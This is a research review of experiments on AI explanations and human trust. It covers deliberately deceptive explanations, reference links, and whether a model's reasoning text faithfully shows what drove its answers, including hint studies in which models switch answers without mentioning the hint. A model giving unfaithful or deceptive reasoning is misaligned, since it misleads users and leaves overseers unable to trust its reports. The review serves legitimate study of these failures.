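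The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. A p-value of 0.41 for a difference of 0.02 implies a standard error of about 0.025, and so a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.03. The references had raised trust by only 0.09 points, so a bad link could have cancelled most of that gain without the experiment detecting it. The text was also the same in both versions and the other links still worked, so someone who found one broken link might reasonably have left the rating unchanged.

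Most participants probably never opened the bad reference. The reference group made about 0.33 more clicks per page than the group without links. If all of these were single clicks on references, people opened a link on about a third of the pages. With four links in an answer, they would have opened the bad one about 8% of the time. The results therefore suggest that few people check references, but provide very little evidence about whether people can recognise a bad source once they open it.

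Participants took longer and clicked more on the first page they saw. Li and Aral checked whether those who got a bad link on that page trusted its answer less, and found no significant difference. This comparison is much less precise, with a confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.15 points.

Google itself made a mistake in the answer about government policy to fight inflation, which included advice to increase government spending and cut tax rates. Those measures fight deflation, when prices fall, and would tend to make inflation worse. One of the references was an article on "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral left this answer out of their comparison of good and bad links because it had no accurate version, but everyone in the reference group still rated it with its references. It was one of only three answers for which references significantly raised trust.

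Participants could have found this error without opening a link if they knew basic economics, and the source's title was a strong hint to anyone who read it. Some may well have noticed, since an average can rise even if a few people lower their ratings. On average, though, references made people more confident in an answer that contained the opposite of what they had asked for.

People reacted more strongly to warnings they could see without clicking. Another group saw orange shading on statements for which Li and Aral had found conflicting evidence and, on some pages, green shading on well-supported statements. The shading lowered trust by 0.16 points overall, and trust was 0.34 points lower on pages with only orange shading than on pages with both colours. A general description of how AI search works, including its weaknesses, had no measurable effect.

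### Why people kept their Eurovision guesses

Readers of the false headlines often followed the AI, but participants in the Eurovision experiment hardly ever did, even when given explanations that sounded sensible. Spillner and colleagues call such explanations "bogus", meaning plausible but unrelated to how the system works.

Each participant guessed whether ten songs from 1980 to 1998 had come first or last. They saw the artist, country and lyrics, and could play a 20-second clip. Then they saw the predictions of an AI called "ABBA-cadabra" and could change their answers. A leader board was meant to encourage them to accept help. But when the AI's prediction differed from their guess, people in both groups switched only about 8% of the time.

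Slightly fewer people switched at least once with bogus explanations than without, but the difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.6), and the average switching rate was the same in both groups. The groups also differed before anyone saw an explanation. People who would later see explanations took longer over their first guesses and got 70% right, compared with 63% in the other group. Three of them knew several of the songs, including one who knew all the winners. People who are surer of their answers have less reason to switch, so the experiment is not evidence that bogus explanations discourage switching.

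It is clearer why intuition prevailed in both groups. Participants had heard the music and knew that the AI had not. In a small pilot study, people given only the artist, country and lyrics were right 66% of the time, and those who also saw a video of the performance were right 84% of the time. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations, five called them plausible but said the AI didn't have enough information. That is a good reason to ignore the AI's prediction whether or not the explanation is faithful.

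Ignoring the AI was also the right policy. Half of its predictions were wrong, and the researchers had fitted them to each participant's guesses. If someone guessed correctly seven times out of ten, the AI contradicted three of the correct guesses and only one of the wrong ones. Switching every time would have reduced the score from seven to five. Participants didn't know this, but their reluctance to switch did little to lower their scores.

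Spillner and colleagues also suspect that people became attached to answers they had already given. This can't be the whole explanation, because Danry and colleagues' participants also answered first and then changed their answers considerably. But those participants used a sliding scale and could go from 4.0 to 3.4 without admitting they had been wrong, while Spillner and colleagues' participants could only keep or reverse their Eurovision guesses.

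The reasons were also different. Headline readers who were told of a bus tour learned what looked like a new fact, whereas Eurovision participants learned only the AI's supposed interpretation of a line of the lyrics, and could read the line and disagree. Still, most of those who commented found the explanations at least somewhat plausible and only two called them implausible, since participants could find the AI's reasoning sensible and still prefer their own.

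### Wrong reasons for right answers

So far, the false reasons that did damage came with false verdicts. A wrong reason is harder to catch when the verdict is correct, because anyone who checks the verdict will find that it is right. Some of Danry and colleagues' "honest" explanations had this problem. GPT-3's explanation supporting a true headline about President Biden's falling approval ratings described a poll on "the vice president's" approval. Its explanation of why another headline was false included the statement that President Obama had nominated two people to the Supreme Court, when he had nominated three. The experiment measured only what people believed about the headlines, so nobody knows whether they also came to believe these errors.

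The danger is greatest for people who use the explanations to learn. Suppose an app correctly identifies a bird as a downy woodpecker and adds that you can tell by its long bill. The downy woodpecker has a short bill, and a long one is a sign of the very similar hairy woodpecker. Beginners who look up the bird will find that the app named it correctly. If they then apply the rule without the app, they will get both species wrong.

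Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, looked for this kind of harm in an experiment with 160 people. Incorrect explanations that came with correct advice reduced people's performance while the AI was helping. They also led people to adopt faulty ways of doing the task, and people did worse once they no longer had the AI. The chess and pension experiments had also tested people without help, but found that empty explanations taught them little.

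Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how incorrect explanations affected 136 people identifying bird species. They took account of participants' expertise and varied how assertively the explanations were worded. Both the incorrect explanations and participants' expertise affected how they relied on the AI. Bird identification suits this question because an experienced birdwatcher can see from the photograph that an explanation is wrong about the length of the bill, while a beginner may not know what to compare the bill with.

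An expert can therefore recognize a wrong reason even when the advice is correct. The expert does best to keep the identification and discard the faulty rule about the bill. Rejecting a correct identification because of that rule would be a mistake, like the mistakes people made when they rejected a good classifier's labels because of random highlighting. A beginner who can't separate the identification from the rule has to accept or reject both.

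### False about the world and false about the model

The remark about the bill is factually wrong. A reason can also be unfaithful, meaning that it misstates why the model produced its output. Either failure can occur without the other, and knowledge of the subject helps people detect only the factual error.

Imagine a fact-checking system that has learned to call headlines false when they contain exclamation marks. It labels the Obama divorce story false and explains that no reliable news outlet has reported a divorce. A reader checks and finds that both the reason and the verdict are correct. The reader may then conclude that the system compares headlines with news reports, which it doesn't. When it later labels a false headline true because it has no exclamation mark, the reader has no warning. Knowing more about the Obamas would not have helped, because the system's claims about them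 were true.

The opposite case is less harmful. For a true headline about Biden visiting US troops in Poland, participants given the deceptive version read that he had never done so. Suppose a real system called the headline false because its records contained no such visit, and gave that as its reason. Anyone who had seen the news would catch the error. They would also learn that the system's records were incomplete or out of date, and could then be more careful with its other verdicts on recent events.

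Danry and colleagues' experiment concerns only claims about the world. The researchers supplied the verdict on each headline, and GPT-3 wrote only the reasons. The honest reasons were therefore no more faithful than the deceptive ones. A participant who believed only the honest reasons would have formed accurate beliefs about the news but still misunderstood how the AI had reached its verdicts.

The Eurovision explanations, by contrast, made a claim about the model, namely that a particular line had shaped its prediction. Participants could judge whether the line was inspiring or trite, but no amount of knowledge about the contest would let them judge whether it had influenced the prediction. The only clues were slips such as the mentions of the singer's delivery. If ChatGPT had discussed only the lyrics, it would have avoided those slips, but its explanations would have been just as unfaithful.

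A reference link implies that the linked page supports the answer, and it may also suggest that the system used the page to write the answer. Either can be false. Readers can check the first by opening the page, but not the second, because a search tool could write an answer and then look for pages that agree with it. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know about vaccines. It matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the tool for questions where checking is impossible, because links added afterwards are no evidence that the tool consults sources before it answers.

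## Whether readers can follow what a model's reasoning text did

The reasoning text that a language model writes before answering can influence the answer, unlike a link added afterwards, because the model generates each new word from all the text so far. This makes it a more promising explanation than ChatGPT's paragraphs about Eurovision lyrics. But it may leave out things that influenced the answer, and readers may be unable to tell which of its sentences had an effect.

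### Causes that the text leaves out

To find out whether reasoning text omits causes of a model's answer, researchers often plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 openly available models in *Lie to Me*, using 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning text acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young cites lower figures from 2025 of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

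These rates are approximate because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Whether readers see an acknowledgement depends on which text they read. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did.

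A reader may see nothing wrong with a text that omits a hint the model was given. In an example from *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered E to a maths problem. When the user suggested B, the right answer, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B without mentioning the suggestion. However, the hint may not have caused every such switch, because the model's answers varied from one run to the next. When Angdembay and colleagues reran these problems without a hint, Llama solved 59% of them. Young reduced this variation by having the models always choose the most likely next word.

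Causes that researchers did not plant can be just as hard to find. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program that picks random numbers. With its settings "max" and "min" at 10 and 2, the program returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the settings "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Their main experiments did not use reasoning text, but when they tested models that wrote it, they still found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the text.

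### Which sentence made the difference?

Even a reasoning text that omits nothing is useful as an explanation only if people can follow it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences influenced later ones. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued in 2020 that people can't judge faithfulness. This experiment comes closer to testing that claim than most because it compares people's beliefs about a model with measurements of the model.

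Levy and colleagues took 15 school maths problems and had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve each one. They then picked a "target" sentence in the reasoning, deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else and had the model write the target again. In their definition, sentence c influences target t if

M(q, all sentences before t) ≉ M(q, all sentences before t except c)

Here q is the maths problem, M is the sentence the model writes next, and ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. The rule excludes the sentence just before the target because the model would write that sentence again if it were removed.

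Another language model rated how similar each new sentence was to the original on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and excluded those in between. They set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so that only the deletion could change the result.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question they saw the problem, the reasoning up to the target and four marked sentences, exactly one of which influenced the target. As a hint, they also saw how the model's replacement for the target began. Those who scored in the top half earned a bonus.

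| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average participant | 29.0% |
| Worst and best participants | 12% and 48% |
| Questions about DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 37.8% |
| Questions about Qwen3's reasoning | 20.9% |
| Most popular answer, where at least half agreed | 40% |

The average of 29.0% across 80 participants has a standard error of about one point, so people did slightly better than chance on these questions. It is less certain that they would on others. If the share of correct answers varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for questions of this kind would be roughly 23% to 35%. The top score of 48% is not much higher than the 40% or so that the best of 80 people would typically score by guessing.

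People spent an average of 52 seconds on each question. Taking longer was not associated with more correct answers, and neither was a scientific background, a higher degree, frequent use of AI or familiarity with reasoning text. But background can't predict much when nearly everyone scores close to chance, and the participants were fairly alike, since all had degrees and 68 of the 80 already knew about reasoning text. The experiment doesn't show how people would do after practising on such deletions and seeing the results.

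On 25 questions, half of the total, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, and that answer was right for 10 of them, or 40%. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Levy and colleagues call this agreement a "shared illusion", which is a little harsh. Guessing would get about six of the 25 right on average, and ten or more only about 7% of the time, so the popular answers may have contained some information.

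The 16.9-point difference between the two models is harder to interpret. The averages imply 24 questions about DeepSeek-R1 and 26 about Qwen3, and the published test allows for differences between participants but not between questions. With the same assumed spread of 20 points, the difference is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. It doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is clear, because people were still wrong on more than 60% of the questions about it.

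### The sprints and the filler sentence

One question was about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants chose between four earlier sentences:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

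The correct answer was C, a filler sentence. When the researchers deleted it, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". B seems the obvious choice because it is the only option that contains the number, but the model still wrote that each sprint is 60 metres when B was deleted, presumably because it could read this in the problem. A careful reader might have ruled out B for this reason, but would have had little basis for choosing C over D.

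The deletion changed what the model wrote next, but one can object that the experiment did not measure whether it also changed the final answer. James runs 540 metres a week (3 × 3 × 60), and the model could easily have reached that answer with either sentence. Someone who said that the model multiplied the three numbers in the problem might have understood its solution well and still got the question wrong.

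Other questions make the objection stronger. In one, Carla has to start a 200 GB download again after her computer restarts. The target sentence is a question about whether she loses her progress, and most people chose the earlier sentence about starting from the beginning. The correct choice was "First, let me break down the problem into parts." When the researchers deleted it, the model wrote a similar sentence to replace it, "Let me break it down step by step", where the target had been. The question about Carla's progress might well have appeared a little later.

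In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the model calculated a total and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" The sentence that mattered was the first, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model stated the total cost instead of questioning it. Because the model always chose the likeliest word, a small change in probability could completely change what it wrote. Suppose it gave "Wait" a 51% chance and "Therefore" 49%. If deleting the opening words shifted each by two points, the model would switch to "Therefore" every time. A participant who thought the opening words hardly mattered would have been nearly right, but would have scored zero on the question.

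The method can also detect a dependence that makes sense to readers. In a problem about a dance class, the target sentence was a proposal to calculate 25% of 16. When the researchers deleted the earlier sentence in which the model worked out that 16 students remained, the model stopped to check who was left. Most participants chose the sentence about the 16 remaining students.

Filler can also affect an answer. On a harder problem, a model that writes "Wait, is that right?" might find a mistake it would otherwise have missed. If a few opening words influence whether the model checks its work, readers who ignore those words miss part of how it reached the answer. Levy and colleagues therefore have a point when they treat spotting such influences as necessary for understanding the text, at least for readers who want a complete account of what the model did. Readers who only want to know which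 facts and calculations produced the answer don't need to understand as much of the text.

Measuring the final answer instead would not fully solve the problem. Angdembay and colleagues point out that a model that can solve a task can often work out the answer again after losing a step. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the step played no part the first time.

Levy and colleagues conclude that models use language under "vastly different rules than humans", but their experiment also had no comparison with reasoning written by people. Readers might be just as bad at guessing how another person's next sentence would change if one earlier remark were missing. The 29% therefore shows that people can't predict the effects of these deletions, but not that the difficulty is special to AI.

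### Errors planted in moral reasoning

The maths texts contained no deliberate flaws, but Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a model's reasoning about moral scenarios and asked people whether they saw any. The model wrote about whether the behaviour in each of 400 scenarios, presented as a picture and a short text, was acceptable. The researchers checked that the reasoning was sound, then left some of it unchanged and added one kind of error to the rest.

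Suppose a picture shows a healthy driver using a parking space for disabled people. Reasoning with an omission might mention the parked car and conclude "unacceptable" without saying who the space is for. Reasoning with a contradiction might describe the space as reserved and later as open to everyone. Reasoning with an invented detail might mention a wheelchair user waiting nearby who isn't in the picture.

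Each of 800 online workers saw one scenario with one piece of reasoning and one verdict. The verdict was correct in half of the versions. The workers first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system, both from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Difference from sound reasoning, in points | Agreement | Trust |
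|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 23.9 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 53.5 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50.8 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Park and colleagues recorded how often people objected to sound reasoning, so their results show how well people could tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, as well as how suspicious they were. If half of the texts were sound and half contained a contradiction, people would judge about 77% of them correctly. For omissions, the figure would be 62%. Contradictions and invented details also lowered trust by about one point. People did much better here than with most of the explanations in earlier experiments, probably because they could compare the sentences with one another and with the picture. The researchers also told people what to look for, which an ordinary user would have to think of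 unprompted.

The wording of the question may partly explain the low rate for omissions. Someone who notices a missing step might reasonably still say that the text contains no "factual or logical error", and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some omissions may have seemed too obvious to mention. Their tests of AI models as checkers suggest that the instructions matter. A checker caught 31% of omissions when given a general instruction to find errors and 79% when the instruction described the types of error. It wrongly flagged 20% of the sound texts in both cases. They did not test whether describing the types of error would also help people.

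Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, using words such as "might" or "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. The researchers conclude that confident wording makes people scrutinize reasoning less. But these three rates average 46%, close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). The rates therefore seem to include cases where people reported errors in sound reasoning.

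Confident wording may thus have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not there were any. In the regression, it lowered the log-odds of reporting an error by 0.49 compared with neutral wording. Applied to the average rates in the table, a shift of that size would reduce detection of omissions from 39% to 29% and false alarms from 16% to 10%. The difference between the two rates would shrink from 24 points to 18, so people would become somewhat worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, though by less than the drop in detection suggests. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

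People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (r = −0.29), as were people with more trust, for whom the correlation was stronger (r = −0.45). This could mean that people examine reasoning less closely when they like its conclusion. It could equally mean that finding an error makes them agree less with the conclusion, particularly as they answered the question about errors first. Park and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that agreement reduces attention.

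The evidence is clearer on what happens when someone misses an error. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, about the same as people who saw sound reasoning. Noticing an error therefore went with lower trust, unlike in the experiment where people recognised silly saliency maps and used the age estimates anyway.

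But people were detecting errors here, not unfaithfulness. Park and colleagues edited the texts and chose the verdicts, so even the sound reasoning may not have been faithful. The omissions they introduced were also easier to find than an unmentioned hint, because a missing step leaves a gap in the argument. Llama's derivation of B had no gap, since the maths was complete without the user's suggestion.

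### Whether experts label unfaithfulness or error

Experts who know what unfaithful reasoning tends to look like might do better than online workers. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 reasoning texts as faithful or unfaithful. Four models wrote the texts while answering questions on logic, common misconceptions, maths and biology. The researchers told the experts not to base the label on whether the answer was correct, and to count flawed reasoning as faithful if it truthfully showed what the model did.

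Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the experts could not observe what the models did. The experts relied on visible signs such as skipped steps, reversed conclusions and a one-sided case for the chosen answer. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.81 and 0.97. But they reached it after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't resolve, so the kappa doesn't measure how often two experts would agree independently.

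Angdembay and colleagues later examined the labels in the public release, which differ from those in the original paper:

| Source and answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, right answers | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Paper, wrong answers | 189 | 204 | 52% |
| Release, right answers | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Release, wrong answers | 281 | 233 | 45% |

In the released data, 233 of the 340 unfaithful texts (69%) led to wrong answers, although wrong answers made up 39% of the collection. With the paper's counts, the share is 52%. In both versions, the experts were at least twice as likely to call a text unfaithful if its answer was wrong.

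This might reflect how the models behave. A model that doesn't know the answer may guess and then invent reasons, which would make it both wrong and unfaithful. It might also reflect how the experts judged the texts, since they could have read a text more critically once they knew its answer was wrong. Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the experts could see whether each answer was correct. Even without being told, an expert could often have worked it out.

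In some of the published examples, the experts seem to have judged the quality of the argument. One question asked what ethnic group loves dancing. The model considered each option and chose the Irish, but the correct answer was that there is no ethnic group in which *everyone* loves dancing. The experts' reason for calling the text unfaithful was "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", meaning that the model had settled on an answer first. It may have, but nothing in the text shows that.

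The experts also flagged a text that reached the right answer to a question about what the word "coma" originally stood for. The text stated that the word comes from Greek and concluded that it never stood for anything. The experts said this overturned the earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion follows because a word borrowed from Greek is not an abbreviation.

Reasoning texts with right answers matter most for separating unfaithfulness from error, but their labels are the least stable. The number of these texts labelled unfaithful fell from 185 in the paper to 107 in the release, even though the release has more texts overall. The release's documentation also swapped the codes for right and wrong answers until July 2026, so researchers who relied on it would have confused the two groups.

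Angdembay and colleagues tested how well an answer's correctness alone predicts the labels. They used the AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a random unfaithful text as more suspicious than a random faithful one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and correctness gave 0.70. No automatic measure they tried did better except a language model that read the text, which scored 0.78 overall, 0.83 among right answers and 0.68 among wrong ones. Since correctness doesn't vary within either group, the labels must also reflect something else that a reader can see. This is expected when experts base their labels on visible signs, and it doesn't establish that those signs reveal what the model did.

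A deletion test gives a different picture. The benchmark includes a score for how much the model's confidence in its final answer changes when one step is missing:

score = average over steps of |P(answer with all steps) − P(answer without that step)|

A high score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning, because it means the answer depends on the steps. Yet texts the experts called faithful tended to score *lower*, with an AUROC of 0.35, where 0.5 would mean no relation. Angdembay and colleagues blame the score, because a model that can solve the problem will recover from a deletion. But the experts could also be wrong in some of these cases. If a model can produce the answer without the neat derivation it writes out, the text will look faithful to a person, but the low score will be more accurate.

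The best evidence that the labels capture more than errors and untidy arguments comes from a model's internal activity. Angdembay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama's internal activity to separate texts in which a hint had changed the answer from ordinary ones. On Llama's wrong answers in the benchmark, it distinguished texts that the experts had called unfaithful from the rest slightly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.62. A similar classifier trained only on the questions did not, so the difficulty of the questions is unlikely to explain the result. The result did not hold for Qwen 2.5, the other model they tested, with the same kind of maths hints.

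A clearer test of human readers would use texts that all reach the right answer, some of them only because of a hint. Angdembay and colleagues have assembled such texts, but used them to test programs rather than people. For 47 of the texts Llama wrote with a hint, the model also failed the problem in two further attempts without the hint, which makes it more likely that the hint led to the right answer. A small experiment could mix those 47 texts with ordinary correct solutions of similar difficulty and test whether people can tell the two apart.

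## How placebo and random-explanation controls are built and read

Mixing those two sets of solutions would be a fair test only if they looked alike. If the solutions that depended on a hint were shorter, readers could separate them by length without noticing anything about faithfulness. A bad explanation written for an experiment is difficult to make for the same reason, because it should lack the real explanation's content but otherwise match it.

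An explanation can affect users through more than its content. It fills part of the screen, may make people look at the case for longer and can make the system seem more advanced. If a group that sees real explanations does better than a group that sees none, any of these could be the reason, so some experimenters add a third group that sees placebic or random explanations. Most of the experiments reviewed in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) used a group without explanations as the baseline. The survey describes a proposal to use placebic or random explanations instead.

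Experimenters need a group without explanations as well as one with placebic or random explanations, because a bad explanation can do harm. In a test with tweets, users trusted the middle classifier more with faithful highlighting than with random highlighting, but no more than with no highlighting. Without the group that saw no highlighting, faithful highlighting would have seemed to raise trust.

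### What each control lets through

A placebic explanation is worded like a reason and appears where the real explanation would, but it is usually shorter, and it is hard to write one with no content at all. The diet app's placebic text promised the best result. Even "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated" reveals that software chose the exercise, when pupils might otherwise have assumed that a teacher did. An experimenter can check for such content by showing the sentence to other people and asking what they learned from it.

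Random highlighting matches the real kind in colour, layout and number of words, but some of the random words will be ones the classifier used. Papenmeier and colleagues measured this leak when they ran each classifier on the highlighted words alone. This is how often their best one gave the same label as it had for the whole tweet:

| Words kept | Faithful | Random |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 58% |
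| Four | 98% | 74% |

The result for four random words was halfway between guessing (50%) and the faithful result. A simple model can explain this. Suppose a 15-word tweet contains two words, either of which is enough to determine the label, and the classifier guesses if it sees neither. The chance that four random words include neither is (11 × 10)/(15 × 14), or 52%. The classifier gives the original label in the other 48% of cases and in half of the 52%, for a total of 74%. For one random word, the same model gives 57%, close to the measured 58%.

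The leak also varied between the ten sets of tweets. The random words reproduced 93% of the best classifier's labels in one set, but only 53% in two others. Some people in the "random" group therefore saw highlighting that was nearly as faithful as the real explanations by this measure, which would make the two groups' reactions more alike. A researcher could exclude influential words from the random selection, but the highlighting would then skip nearly every insult and look even stranger than random highlighting.

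For images, a program can draw a saliency map without using the picture or the model, as Chu and colleagues did when they scattered spots near the edges of photographs. Such a map can copy the blur and colours of a real one but contains no information about the model. However, it marks places that real maps rarely mark, and after ten photographs people may realise that the highlight stays near the edge whatever the picture shows.

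Colin and colleagues used maps of whatever stood out visually as a control, to rule out the possibility that any map would help people just by making them more engaged in the task. These maps look more sensible than spots at the edge, but they also reveal more about what the classifier used, because it often used whatever stands out in a photograph. When it used something else, the map draws people's attention to the wrong place. A difference in performance between real and control maps can therefore arise because the real maps help or because the control maps mislead, and only comparison with the group without maps can show which.

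Maps from another model resemble the real ones more closely. Chu and colleagues applied the same method to the same photographs, so both kinds of map had much the same texture. However, two networks trained to estimate ages will tend to use some of the same parts of the picture, including the face. Finding out how unfaithful such a map is requires testing it on the network that made the estimate, for example by covering the marked regions and measuring how much the estimate changes.

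Explanations swapped between cases match the real ones best, but they still carry any information that applies to every case, and they may fit by accident if two cases are similar. Randomly shuffling 60 explanations returns one, on average, to its own case, so researchers use a derangement, a shuffle that leaves nothing in its original place.

### Narratives about the wrong week

*Quality Without Usefulness*, the May 2026 study cited earlier, shuffled written explanations so that none stayed in its original place (a derangement). Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and then acted as non-expert readers, and no people served as judges.

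The explanations concerned a program that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. For each of 60 weeks, the judges saw the forecast, its inputs, how much each input had influenced it, and the program's typical error. They had to say whether the forecast was off by less than 5%, 5 to 15%, 15 to 30%, or more than 30%. In two of the three conditions, they also read a narrative of up to six bullet points about either that week or a different one.

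| Narrative | Judgements | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| Real | 240 | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| Swapped | 240 | 0.458 | 3.90 |

The accuracy figures are close together, but the content of the explanations had little chance to affect accuracy in this task. The right answer was "5 to 15%" for 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always gave that answer would have scored 0.483, better than any of the three groups.

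The published example narrative shows both ways a swap can be imperfect. Its advice to allow a margin of about 25 kilowatt-hours is based on the program's overall record, so it would be equally true of any other week. The narrative also opens with the forecast for its own week, 175.44, so anyone who compared this number with another week's forecast would notice the swap.

The paper attributes the rise in confidence to the presence of text rather than its content, but the evidence for this is thin. Real narratives raised confidence significantly compared with no narrative (p = 0.002). Swapped narratives narrowly missed significance on the same comparison (p = 0.051), but they did not differ significantly from real ones either (p = 0.12). Judging by the averages, about two-thirds of the rise came from having any narrative and one-third from its content, though the data are also consistent with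 the content adding nothing or more than a third.

Another experiment in the study, in which the researchers gave the program false, abnormal inputs such as extremely low recent consumption in winter, had a clearer result. The judges were asked whether each forecast was reliable. They recognised 30% of the bad forecasts when they saw no narrative and 15% when they saw one, although the narratives correctly described how the program had used those inputs. Because this experiment had no swapped narratives, it can't show whether the judges were responding to the content or to the presence of a fluent text. The experiment also doesn't show that people would make the same mistake.

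### Two separate checks

Researchers should check the fidelity of both the real and the control explanations before running an experiment. Papenmeier and colleagues gave three reasons: highlighted words that make sense to people may not reflect the classifier, randomly highlighted words may reveal something about it, and the few cases participants see may be unlike the rest.

An explanation can pass a fidelity check and still be incomplete. The study's middle classifier chooses the label that more words in a tweet count towards. If five words count towards "offensive" and four towards "harmless", any one of the five is enough to reproduce the "offensive" label by itself. Faithful highlighting for this classifier scored 100% on the check, but a reader who saw four red words would not know that the counts were close.

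The other check is to show the explanations to people who won't take part in the main experiment and ask how plausible they look, as Nourani and colleagues did with their boxes on images of cats and dogs. These people should resemble the participants, since a doctor and a patient may disagree about which part of an X-ray looks relevant.

Neither check can replace the other. Suppose outside raters give faithful highlighting 4.2 out of 5 for plausibility and random highlighting 2.1, and participants then trust the faithful version more. They may only have preferred the more plausible-looking words. To test this, the researcher could draw 50 random sets of words for each tweet and keep one that raters score at about 4.2 but that reproduces the label no more often than guessing. If participants still trusted the faithful version more, plausibility would be an unlikely reason. If they trusted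 both versions equally, plausibility would probably explain the original difference, provided the experiment was large enough to detect one.

### How much data a claim of "no difference" needs

Many conclusions about placebic explanations depend on two groups having similar results. A p-value above 0.05 is not enough to show this, because small experiments often produce such p-values even when the groups differ a lot. An equivalence test, like those in the Social Security experiment, can show it by checking that the difference is below a chosen limit in both directions, but it needs far more data.

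Suppose people follow the advice about 75% of the time with both real and placebic explanations, and a difference of less than 5 points wouldn't matter. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / d²

n = 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 8.57 / 0.05² ≈ 1,285

Here p is the rate at which people follow the advice and d is the chosen limit. The 1.645 sets the significance level of each of the two tests at 5%. The 1.282 corresponds to a 10% chance that each test fails if the true difference is zero, so both pass 80% of the time. With 1,285 decisions per group, both tests pass only if the observed rates are within about 2.2 points of each other. Halving the limit to 2.5 points would require four times as many decisions.

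Participants usually make many decisions each, so the decisions are not independent and the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If people's underlying follow rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, ρ is 0.15²/(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.12. With 20 decisions each, the factor is 3.28, and each group needs about 4,215 decisions from 211 people. Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment had 80 people per group. Under the same assumptions, an experiment of that size could demonstrate equivalence only if the two observed rates came within half a point of each other.

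*Quality Without Usefulness* set a similar limit of about 5 points, or an odds ratio between 0.84 and 1.20. An odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer in two groups, and 1 means no difference. The 95% interval for the odds ratio comparing swapped narratives with no narrative ran from 0.58 to 1.89. The paper calls the three groups "indistinguishable on accuracy", which is true of this experiment, but an interval this wide leaves room for a sizeable difference.

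### Believing that an AI is helping

Separately from placebic explanations, researchers use "placebo effect" for what happens when people wrongly believe that an AI is helping them. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) tested this with word puzzles in which people rearranged letters to spell a word. The researchers told some participants that an AI would adjust the difficulty by watching them through a webcam, but nothing adjusted it.

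In the second experiment, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the sham AI and 40 without. They expected to solve 24.4 with it and 21.1 without it, but solved a little over 24 (about 61%) both times, so their forecast was accurate for the sham AI and too low for working alone. Afterwards, they still believed they had done better with the AI.

The first experiment had 255 participants in three groups. One group read that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, a claim they could check. The puzzles came in random order, but this group agreed more than the control group that the difficulty had adapted well (4.3 against 3.5 out of 7). The random order may have helped to mislead them, because people probably made most of their mistakes on long words, and the puzzle after a long word will usually be shorter by chance, which would fit the description they had read.

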